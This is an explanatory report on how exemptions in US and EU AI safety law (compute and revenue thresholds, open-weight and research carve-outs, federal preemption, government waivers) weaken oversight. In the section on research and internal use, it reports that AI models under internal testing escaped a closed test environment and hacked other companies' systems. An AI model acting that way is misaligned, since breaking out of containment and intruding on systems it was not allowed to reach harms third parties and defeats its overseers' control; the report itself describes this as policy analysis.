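# Exemptions from AI safety obligations and their effect on collective oversight

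## What is an exemption from a safety obligation?

In September 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security put into effect a revised policy on its own use of artificial intelligence (AI). The policy forbids some uses, including improper large-scale surveillance of individuals. It also allows the department's chief AI officer to waive any requirement, including the prohibitions, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*.

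An AI system that fails, or that someone misuses, can hurt people who had no part in building it, and governments have begun to address that risk through law. A safety obligation is a duty to test, report, secure, limit or submit to inspection that protects people other than the one who bears it. For example, a statute may require a company to test a model for dangerous abilities, report accidents, guard the model against theft or admit inspectors. An exemption is any provision that frees some actor or activity from an obligation that binds others in a similar position. Collective oversight is the power of legislatures, courts, regulators, auditors, other states and the public to see what an actor does, question it and stop it. Exemptions affect oversight because a safety obligation is often the only reason outsiders get to see anything an actor does.

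### Who bears the duty, and for which models

A developer is an organisation that builds an AI model, and a deployer is one that puts it to use. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system is a deployer. A company that trains a model and runs it for its own customers is both.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so drafters often use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. By a common approximation, training a language model takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of a word in the training text). Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13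 operations, or about 10^26. A leading AI chip of 2023 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, so ten thousand of them would take about 116 days at full speed, and in practice two or three times as long, because chips seldom run near their peak. Training compute is only a rough measure of what a model can do, since better methods and data can make a model more capable without more operations.

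An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Its developer cannot recall the copies, so any duty that depends on the developer's continuing control is hard to apply. Internal deployment is a company's use of a model it built, without releasing it to customers. A duty that begins only when a company sells or publishes a model does not cover this use.

### Five forms of exemption

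*Unrules* (Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters, 2021), a Stanford Law Review study of US federal regulation, divides exemptions into carveouts and dispensations. A carveout is written into the rule and covers everyone who meets its terms. A dispensation comes later, when an official releases a particular person or firm and leaves the rule unchanged for everyone else. Scope exclusions, thresholds and grandfathering are carveouts in this sense, and waivers are dispensations. Preemption is neither, because it removes the power to make or enforce the rule.

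A scope exclusion is an exemption written into a rule's definition of what it covers, so nobody has to apply for it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The legislature decides what to exclude, though it may present the decision as one that others made for it. EU lawmakers justified the national security exclusion by pointing to the treaty article that leaves national security to the member states. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, reply that the EU's Court of Justice had already held, in a 2020 case on telecommunications data, that this article does not make EU law inapplicable, so on their reading the treaty did not require the exclusion. The exclusion has no end date, but a system can lose it if its use changes.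 A military system that police forces take over for law enforcement comes within the Act, at least on paper.

A rule can exclude people explicitly, where anyone can read it, or by not mentioning them. For example, the US workplace safety agency tightened its limit on benzene, a carcinogen, for refineries and other petrochemical plants but left out gas station attendants, the largest group of exposed workers. Coglianese and colleagues point out that US agencies have no inherent procedural duty to state whom a new rule omits. The lay public probably won't notice such an omission, though industry insiders will.

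A threshold is a size, revenue or computing level below which an obligation does not apply. SB 53, for instance, keeps its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The legislature, or an agency acting for it, sets and publishes the number. It can be much harder to find out which firms fall below it, since outsiders may not know a private company's revenue or how much computing went into its models. A firm loses the exemption automatically when it grows past the threshold. Over some years, firms can also learn to rearrange their business so that it qualifies for the exemption.

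A waiver is a decision by an official to lift an obligation in a particular case. In July 2026 the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove the products of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, from their systems. According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products*, an agency could ask for a waiver in writing within 60 days, giving its reason and any other steps it would take to reduce the risk. The government's cybersecurity agency then approves or refuses the request in writing. The same order also excludes national security systems from its scope, so one text can combine several forms of exemption. The Homeland Security chief AI officer's power to waive the department's own AI policy is looser. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the officer must coordinate with relevant officials, record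 the reasons and stay within the law, but a critic quoted by FedScoop found no notice to Congress or the public and no expiry date.

Such secrecy is common in US law. Coglianese and colleagues randomly sampled 75 provisions from federal statutes and 75 from federal regulations that let agencies release businesses from a duty. Only 15% of the statutory provisions and 20% of the regulatory ones contained anything like a requirement to disclose. The researchers found nothing online for more than half of the provisions, and found a list of who had received relief for no more than a fifth. The Federal Communications Commission is unusual in posting waiver requests and its decisions on them. The public learned only through a leak to the press that the Environmental Protection Agency had released dozens of oil refineries from a duty to buy renewable fuel credits.

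Grandfathering exempts what existed before a rule, either temporarily or permanently. The EU's AI Act as first passed gave general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 two more years to comply. Here too the legislature decides and the text is public, and the exemption may end on a fixed date. Without an end date, it can last as long as the exempt thing does, which gives owners a reason to keep that thing in use. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 applied certain pollution limits only to new or significantly modified plants, and owners responded by keeping old plants running longer, even though new ones would have been cleaner.

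Preemption occurs when a higher level of government bars a lower one from making or enforcing its own rules. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year bar on the enforcement of state AI laws, which the Senate then struck out by 99 votes to 1. The higher legislature decides in public, and the bar lasts until repeal unless the law sets an end date, as the House's version did. Preemption acts as an exemption when the higher level of government doesn't replace the duties it blocks with an equivalent one. If it does, the duty has only moved to the higher level. The law can also make exceptions to preemption. Federal law stops US states from setting their own stricter limits on vehicle emissions, but a federal waiver in 2009 released California from that bar, which led to more obligations for carmakers.

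### How common exemptions are

Critics of regulation in the United States have long measured its burden by counting pages and, more recently, words. Researchers at the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University, built a database of how often federal regulations use *shall*, *must*, *may not*, *prohibited* and *required*. Coglianese and colleagues adopted this method and added a second list, of words that lift duties: *waive*, *exclude*, *except*, *exempt* and *variance*, with their inflected forms. Two coders with legal training checked 150 randomly chosen instances in context and found that 95% had the expected meaning.

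| Source of law | Words that lift duties | Words that impose duties | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Register (the government's daily gazette), 2016 | 146,894 | 746,742 | 1 : 5.1 |
| Code of Federal Regulations, 2017 | 241,225 | 1,429,897 | 1 : 5.9 |
| United States Code (federal statutes), 2019 | 80,566 | 524,647 | 1 : 6.5 |

The 1,210 regulations with the largest economic effects between 1982 and 2016 had one word that lifts a duty for every 6.0 that impose one, and 84% of the regulations contained at least one word that lifts a duty. Tax regulations had the highest ratio, about one to three. In the Code of Federal Regulations, the ratio hardly changed between 2005 and 2017 because both kinds of word increased by about a fifth.

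Counting words is a crude way to measure exemptions. An exception for a fishing boat counts the same as one for a whole industry, and *except* alone makes up half of the relieving words in the Code. *Unrules* makes a fair case that this method mostly undercounts exemptions. One sentence that lets an administrator waive "the provisions of this subpart" can undo hundreds of *musts*, and most waivers never appear in the texts that the researchers searched. Although the figures are not specific to AI law, they suggest that exemptions are more than an occasional flaw in regulation, at least in the United States. Someone who reads only the duties in an AI statute will probably overestimate what it requires.

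### What is not an exemption

An exemption lifts a duty that would otherwise apply, so a country with no law on AI testing has exempted nobody from testing. The same is true where companies have only made voluntary promises. Nor is a company exempt from a rule just because the rule is irrelevant to it. To use an example from Coglianese and colleagues, a rule on car brakes does not cover banks' capital reserves, but that does not make the banks exempt. A useful test is whether anyone in a similar position has the duty. If no one does, the complaint is about a missing rule, and the remedy is to write one.

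Some apparent exemptions only move the duty to another law. The AI Act seems to exclude much of transport, but Constantino and van der Linden argue that this is essentially not an exemption, because the requirements for such systems go into existing transport legislation.

Lax enforcement is harder to distinguish from an exemption. The White House budget office told federal agencies to stop, by 3 April 2026, any high-impact use of AI that did not meet its minimum safeguards, such as testing before deployment. Homeland Security posted an updated account of its safeguards only months after that date, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. If the department continued any use without the safeguards in the meantime, it breached a duty that still applied to it. In the same update, the border agency moved an identity-checking tool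 for travellers out of the high-impact class, gave no reason and deleted the tool's earlier entries on risk. This is much closer to an exemption, because the stricter duties no longer apply to the tool.

Coglianese and colleagues would count a decision not to enforce as effectively a dispensation, and for the people at risk the result may well be the same. Legally, though, an unenforced duty remains on the books, and the next official can enforce it. Those who bear it may also be unsure whether they can safely ignore it. Almendares and Gilbert (2021), in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards*, argue that when a state leaves a precise rule unenforced, the people under it learn fairly clearly that the state lacks the means to enforce it, and some break it with impunity. When the state leaves a vaguer standard unenforced, they learn this less clearly and may comply although nobody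 could have made them. A written exemption removes the doubt about whether the duty will be enforced, so those exempted have one less reason to be cautious.

Rules are generalisations, so some exemptions from them do good. The Federal Communications Commission let Google run a radar-based motion sensor above the usual power limit, partly to help people with impaired movement control their devices by gesture, but only after it had found little risk of interference to other users of the spectrum. US officials also routinely exempted deepwater oil drilling from requirements to test blowout preventers, the valves meant to seal a well in an emergency. They approved exemptions for the Deepwater Horizon rig days before it exploded in 2010, and Coglianese and colleagues judge that such exemptions appear to have contributed to the disaster. These exemptions weakened a check that protected people from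 the operator's mistakes. Exemptions from AI safety obligations could resemble either case, so each one raises the question of when freeing one group changes who controls the risk.

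## Which AI developers fall outside the safety rules?

The main safety obligations on AI developers in the United States and the European Union apply to only a few companies. A developer may fall outside them because it is small, publishes its model's weights, or keeps the model for research or its own use. In the United States, Congress may also bar the states from regulating developers that no federal law covers. Some of these exemptions are already law, and others appear in bills that may never pass.

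| Measure | What it is | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | State law on frontier AI safety | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | State law on frontier AI safety | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | State law on frontier AI safety | Among the state laws that the FRONTIER Act would displace |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill in the US House of Representatives | Not passed; a sponsor is revising it |
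| Anthropic's draft bill | Draft that an AI developer has shown to members of Congress | Private draft, under revision |
| Executive Order 14409 | Presidential order creating voluntary reviews of models | In force; its framework was still unpublished in mid-October |
| AI Act, European Union | Regulation binding in all member states | Duties on general-purpose models apply since August 2025 |

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill might reach a floor vote in December, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The bill lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors must then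 introduce it again.

### Size

California's SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above a set computing threshold. Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue, including that of their affiliates, must publish a safety framework, which explains how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Smaller developers covered by the law must still publish a short report with each new model and report serious incidents to the state, but only the larger developers face the law's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

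New York's RAISE Act has the same revenue threshold. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with legislators to use revenue instead when she signed the bill. Illinois's SB 315 is closely related to both laws, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

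The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, then sorts developers by revenue and AI spending. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report when it releases a model and report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over the past three years, would also have to publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit and register with the Department of Commerce. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, would have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge at least every six months whether its precautions are adequate. The yearly audit only checks whether a company follows its own framework.

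An earlier draft, from June, used annual revenue above $500 million as its threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The same month, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed covering developers of very large models that have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a note by the law firm Baker Botts. Requiring developers to pass both tests instead of either one could exempt a company with wealthy investors and almost nothing to sell, as well as a company that sells a popular AI service but spends little on training.

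| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of its best model | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 |
| Revenue, last year | $20 million | $900 million |
| Revenue, last three years | $40 million | $1.5 billion |
| AI spending, last year | $1.5 billion | $350 million |
| AI spending, last three years | $3 billion | $800 million |
| "Large" under SB 53 and RAISE? | No | Yes |
| "Large" under the FRONTIER Act? | No, too little revenue | No, too little spending |
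| Above Anthropic's proposed line? | Yes, by spending | Yes, by revenue |

Company B's budget is plausible. If leading chips from 2023 run at 40% of their peak speed, 2 × 10^26 operations take about 139 million chip-hours, which would cost about $278 million at $2 per chip-hour. Companies somewhat like Company A also exist. For example, Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion in 2024 with no product on sale.

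Earning no revenue does not make Company A's model less dangerous. Under the FRONTIER Act, A would still have to report incidents, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its model by emergency order, since that power covers frontier developers of any size. But A would not have to produce a framework, undergo an audit or report regularly on the risks from its own use of the model. The Secretary could therefore suspend the model but would have few ways to learn of a reason to do so before something went wrong.

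The argument for size thresholds is that compliance has fixed costs, which a rich company can easily afford but which could bankrupt a small one. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, praised it for covering only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models". Fixed costs are a good reason to have some threshold, but a weaker reason to add a revenue test to a computing test, because very few startups can pay for a training run of several hundred million dollars. Among developers that use more than 10^26 operations, a revenue test mostly determines which well-funded laboratories get lighter duties.

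Thresholds also become outdated as AI methods improve. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but never lower them, even though it directs them to target the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. Suppose that better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. If a model takes 10^26 operations in 2026, an equally capable one would take 2.5 × 10^25 in 2028, and its developer would have no obligations under the bill. The power to raise thresholds would let officials keep ordinary companies outside the rules as computing gets cheaper, but only Congress could extend the rules to small but dangerous models.

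### Open weights

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which directs officials to build a classified test of how well AI models can attack and defend computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The process is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. The order does not distinguish open models from closed ones.

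The distinction between closed and open models came in August, when White House staff showed companies the framework for carrying out the order. It covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either phrase, according to people who described it to Axios for its *Scoop*. They added that the framework includes an explicit statement that it does not restrict open models after release. The administration did not publish the text. Neil Chilson, an AI policy specialist at the Abundance Institute, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the test but saw no good reason to hide how the programme works, as Mitchell reported in *SCOOP* (2026).

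The framework is voluntary, so leaving open models out of it removes no legal duty. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework could have gaps if a major developer declines to join. The exclusion may still matter in practice, because companies may not feel entirely free to refuse a voluntary review after what the administration did in June. It used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market until the company improved their security, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

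Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, defends the exclusion in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026). He argues mainly that open and closed models have different lifecycles. The developer of a closed model controls its safeguards, servers and release date, so a government test examines the product customers will use. After an open release, anyone can retrain the model or connect it to new tools, so the test result may be out of date within days while the model still looks government-approved. Oktenli also argues that reviews would favour large companies over small ones and help China by making American open models slower and more expensive to release. He adds that hospitals, utilities and agencies can run open models on their own machines, and that independent researchers can inspect them. He proposes testing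 the systems people actually run, with their tools and permissions, and having open developers publish reproducible evaluations.

The lifecycle argument shows that testing a model before release can't show that every later version is safe. But it also supports more testing before release, because that is the developer's last chance to withhold the model. If the original model can already help an attacker break into a power company, the attacker doesn't need to modify it. The competition argument is stronger against a compulsory review that takes months than against a voluntary 30-day review.

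Nolan reports two objections to the exclusion of open models in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Some critics point out that it leaves out the models that worry Washington most, the open releases of the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, although a voluntary American framework would probably not have reached those companies anyway. Some companies that work with open models fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Officials told the industry in August that they were considering extending the framework to open models, according to Mitchell. The administration had still not published the framework by 13 October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers as one of the unresolved questions.

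The FRONTIER Act gives no special treatment to developers who release their models openly. Letting others copy and modify a model counts as deploying it, and the bill lists releasing its weights among the changes that can require a new public report.

The EU's AI Act exempts open-source developers from some duties. The developer of a general-purpose model must normally keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. Article 53(2) lifts both duties if the developer releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on use. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 2(12) also exempts open-source AI systems from the Act, unless they are high-risk, fall under its prohibitions or must meet its transparency rules, such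 as the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine.

The exemption in Article 53(2) does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is above the European threshold but below the one in SB 53, so the developer of a model this size would have to assess and reduce systemic risks in Europe but would have no obligations under SB 53. The European limit on the exemption seems sensible, since being able to inspect published weights doesn't allow outsiders to undo their publication.

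### Research and internal use

The AI Act has two exclusions for research, separate from its exclusion for military and national security uses. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. These provisions benefit universities and also companies, which do most of the work on frontier models. The case for them is that a developer has to be able to build and test a model before it can show a regulator that the model is safe, and that most experiments affect nobody outside the laboratory.

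In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally, with some of their safeguards reduced, escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face later counted 17,600 hacking actions by two models between 9 and 13 July, according to Mitchell. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models broke into other companies' systems during tests. It is doubtful that the exception for real-world testing would cover such an accident, because the exception concerns tests that a developer deliberately runs outside the laboratory.

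It is also unclear whether the Act covers a finished model that a company uses only internally. Duties on general-purpose models generally begin when a developer places the model on the EU market, which a company that keeps a model to itself has arguably never done. Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, supports this reading. It exempts a developer's own model if the developer uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But the recital's next sentence says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The exemption might also exclude a model that writes the code for a company's products, because the model could count as "essential" to them. Recitals guide courts but don't create duties, so the articles better support the reading that the Act does not cover models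 used only internally. On that reading, an AI company could use its most capable model for months to run its own research before the duties for models applied.

American legislators have dealt with internal use more directly. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and the developer must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments. New York largely followed California's text when it revised RAISE. The FRONTIER Act would require such summaries about every three months and would also require the verification organisations of very large developers to examine internal use. These duties all depend on the developer's size. Company A would not have to publish a report on its model until it released the model to others. It could use the model privately for years and would have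 to report only critical incidents.

The unpublished White House framework may restrict internal use in another way. According to Axios, companies would have to keep a model in a high-security environment during the 30-day review, log who uses it and limit their own employees' access. Nolan notes that many earlier proposals overlooked internal use. But a company can avoid these restrictions by not volunteering. Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models close to release, when staff may already have used them for months.

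These definitions also leave developers legal ways to avoid duties. A company can describe a project as research, delay a formal release, or train a model with slightly less computing than the threshold. It can also divide its work among several companies or move part of it to another country. Legislators have closed some of these routes: SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act add up the revenue of affiliates and count later rounds of training towards the 10^26 operations. Another route is to train a small model on the answers of a large one, which passes on some of the large model's abilities for much less computing. An emergency order suspending a model under the FRONTIER Act would normally extend to models later trained on that model's outputs. But the bill's definition of a frontier model doesn't mention them, so their developers might have no duties until an order arrived. Evasion is hard to prove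 because companies can have other reasons for these choices, since small models are cheaper to run and research often precedes release.

### Preemption

A developer that federal law leaves out may still have duties under state law. But Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. States could still regulate those who use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan named SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the clause's targets, so "new" evidently was not limited to future laws.

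For the largest companies, this would move duties to the federal level and add some, such as the licensed verification. States would keep a part in enforcement, because a state attorney general could choose to receive the reports and sue over violations, except while the federal government was suing over the same ones. The limits on state law would also cover smaller developers, because Section 9 defines an AI developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, with no threshold. A company that trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, for example, would have no duty under the federal bill to report the model's theft, and no state could create one. The clauses on disclosure and audits may leave states more room. They refer to catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a risk from frontier models, so a court might let states apply such rules to smaller models.

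Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would remove more overseers. Only the Department of Commerce could try to stop a model because of catastrophic risk, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) says that the draft, unlike the FRONTIER Act, would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model for that reason. The judge would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, objected that the draft did not mention the harm of not stopping the model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

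Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law. After the leak, its head of federal affairs conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough", and the company promised to revise it, according to Hashim and to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The FRONTIER Act would similarly limit federal officials. None of them, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through the bill's emergency procedure. This protects companies from arbitrary orders but makes the public's safety depend more on one department.

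The industry's main argument for preemption is the cost of following many different laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The figure covers state AI laws in general, so it is a poor guide to the cost of three laws that bind a handful of frontier developers. Matt Schruers, who heads the group, makes a more modest and seemingly sounder argument that contradictory state rules burden small businesses most, and that some may withdraw from a state rather than comply.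 Frontier safety laws probably have few such contradictions, because New York borrowed so much from California.

Opponents reply that states can test rules which Congress later adopts. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, has proposed a rule that would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents. At a December debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he criticized a three-year bar on state laws, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI". The sponsors' wider June draft contained a three-year limit, but Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act as introduced has no end date, so his objection applies to it more strongly.

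State safety obligations can also disappear without a federal statute. In December 2025 President Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain broadband funds. The department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a milder law before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the new law dropped important safety and testing requirements and maintains that the President has no power to cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado's change suggests that pressure may be enough to weaken a state law, although the state may have had other reasons to rewrite it.

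On 19 November 2026 Trahan proposed to turn Section 9(b) into a federal floor, which would override state laws only if they protect people less well than the federal one. This would remove much of the exemption, because states could again impose duties on developers that the federal law does not cover. By the end of November she had released a summary but not the full text, so it was not clear who would decide which law protects people better. The laws can be hard to compare. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents, while the FRONTIER Act gives them 72 hours, but California would require a safety framework from Company B and the federal bill would not. If courts compared the laws clause by clause, California would lose its deadline but could still require the framework. If they compared the laws as a whole, California might keep both rules or lose both.

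## How far do governments exempt their own use of AI?

Governments use AI for tasks such as finding battlefield targets, checking travellers' identities and deciding benefit claims. They have exempted their armed forces and intelligence services from many of the safety obligations they impose on other users. Civilian agencies usually have obligations, but in the United States an official at the agency itself can often waive them.

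### Exclusions in European law

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of who uses them. The exclusion therefore also covers a private contractor that runs such a system for an intelligence service. Because the clause mentions only AI systems, a company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU probably keeps its duties for that model even if an army is among its customers.

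Many systems are useful to both soldiers and police officers. Recital 24 explains how the Act treats them:

| Purpose for which the supplier sells the system | Actual use | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Military only | Military | No |
| Military only | A police force takes it over | Yes, and the police force must make it comply |
| Military and law enforcement | Either | The supplier must comply, but the military's own use stays outside the Act |
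| Civilian or law enforcement | An army or intelligence service adopts it | Not to that use |

The word "exclusively" stops a supplier from escaping the Act by finding one military buyer for a civilian product. It constrains the buyer much less, because the Act doesn't define national security, and a government can describe the surveillance of a suspected terrorist cell as either national security or law enforcement. The Act lets police use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack, and they normally need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. An intelligence service watching the same place through the same cameras would need no such approval under the Act, though national law might still require a warrant. A court could reject the government's description, but only if someone found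 out about the cameras and sued.

In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature. The treaty does not cover national defence at all. Under Article 3(2), a state also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions.

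This condition adds little, because human rights treaties already bind the states. A state that relies on the exclusion avoids the duties the Convention would have added, such as assessing the risks of an AI system and documenting it well enough for the people it affects to challenge a decision. But the condition does make it harder for a government to argue that the exclusion also exempts it from human rights law.

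### Waivers in American civilian agencies

The duties of US agencies come mainly from executive branch instructions, which a president can change without Congress. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued the most important of these, memorandum M-25-21, in April 2025. It requires minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. According to the National Law Review, the practices include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, human oversight, continuous monitoring and a way to appeal.

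The agency's own chief AI officer can waive one or more of these practices for a particular system. FedScoop reports that one ground for a waiver is that the practice would "create an unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, adds that agencies must publish their waivers with a justification. The National Archives has set itself a stricter rule, allowing waivers only in "exceptional circumstances".

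Agencies appear to use this power rarely. FedScoop found that most don't mention waivers in their public lists of AI uses, and that a few mention the possibility without using it. The Department of Energy is one of the few agencies with a waiver in use. It excuses a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The tool searches documents for lessons from earlier work, and the department had classed it as not high-impact, so it may not have needed the waiver. Nobody seems to have published a government-wide count of waivers, or of extensions of the April 2026 deadline for meeting the minimum practices.

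The small number of waivers offers limited reassurance, because an agency that classes a use as ordinary has no minimum practices to waive. Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in 2025 (ExecutiveGov, *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*) and classed 445 of them, about 12%, as high-impact (Government Executive, 2026). FedScoop found that agencies vary substantially in how they disclose high-impact uses. Brookings' *Assessing the State of AI Adoption Across the Federal Government* counts 256 uses that support law enforcement in the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security alone. Some of these, such as translation, are no doubt harmless, but a mistake in others could deprive someone of their liberty. When the border agency reclassified its tool for checking travellers' identities, it no longer had to meet the stricter duties and needed no waiver.

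M-25-21 also excludes AI in national security systems, as Mondaq's *OMB Directs Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption and Devise Governance Strategy* notes. Federal law defines these to include systems used for intelligence, military command, weapons and classified information. The public inventory also leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, so the figures above do not cover their use of AI.

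### The Homeland Security directive

The Department of Homeland Security revised its Directive 139-08 in September 2026. The directive is stricter than the government-wide policy in one respect, since it also applies to the department's intelligence units and national security systems. But the chief AI officer's new power to waive its rules covers the ban on improper mass surveillance and also the rule against relying solely on an AI output to arrest or search someone or refuse them government benefits.

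Waivers must respect the law and government-wide policy. This condition substantially limits waivers for ordinary high-impact systems, because the department would still have to follow M-25-21 or publish a waiver from it. It is a weak limit on waivers for national security systems, which M-25-21 does not cover, and on waivers of prohibitions that exist only in the directive. In those cases the officer could apparently lift a rule without telling anyone outside the department. The officer could not authorise unlawful surveillance, but could authorise surveillance that the department considers lawful even though its own directive treats it as improper.

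Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that a rule with "its own off switch is not a rule". This goes too far, since many sensible rules allow waivers. His stronger, more specific objection is that neither the privacy office nor the civil rights office has to review the decision independently. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, expects that any competent officer could write a justification that explains away a conflict with other policies. Neither cited a waiver that the officer had granted.

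A contract from the same month shows why they worry. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, part of the department, agreed to pay Thomson Reuters Special Services $125 million for services that could monitor a million people and identify possible crimes before they happen. The agency said it would check any use of AI under the contract against the directive. The revision also narrowed the job of the department's chief privacy officer, who used to ensure that AI did not "erode" privacy protections and now ensures that it complies with established safeguards. If the AI officer waives a safeguard, the privacy officer presumably has less to enforce.

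The revision also changed when human oversight is required. According to MeriTalk, the earlier version required it wherever the department used AI for significant or final decisions, and the new one requires it for high-impact uses. This safeguard against the department's mistakes therefore depends even more on how the department classifies each system.

### The June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which tells the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) points out that the earlier memorandum came with a framework that banned some uses of AI, identified others as high-impact and set minimum practices for those. The new memorandum has no such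 framework. It forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", which adds little to existing law.

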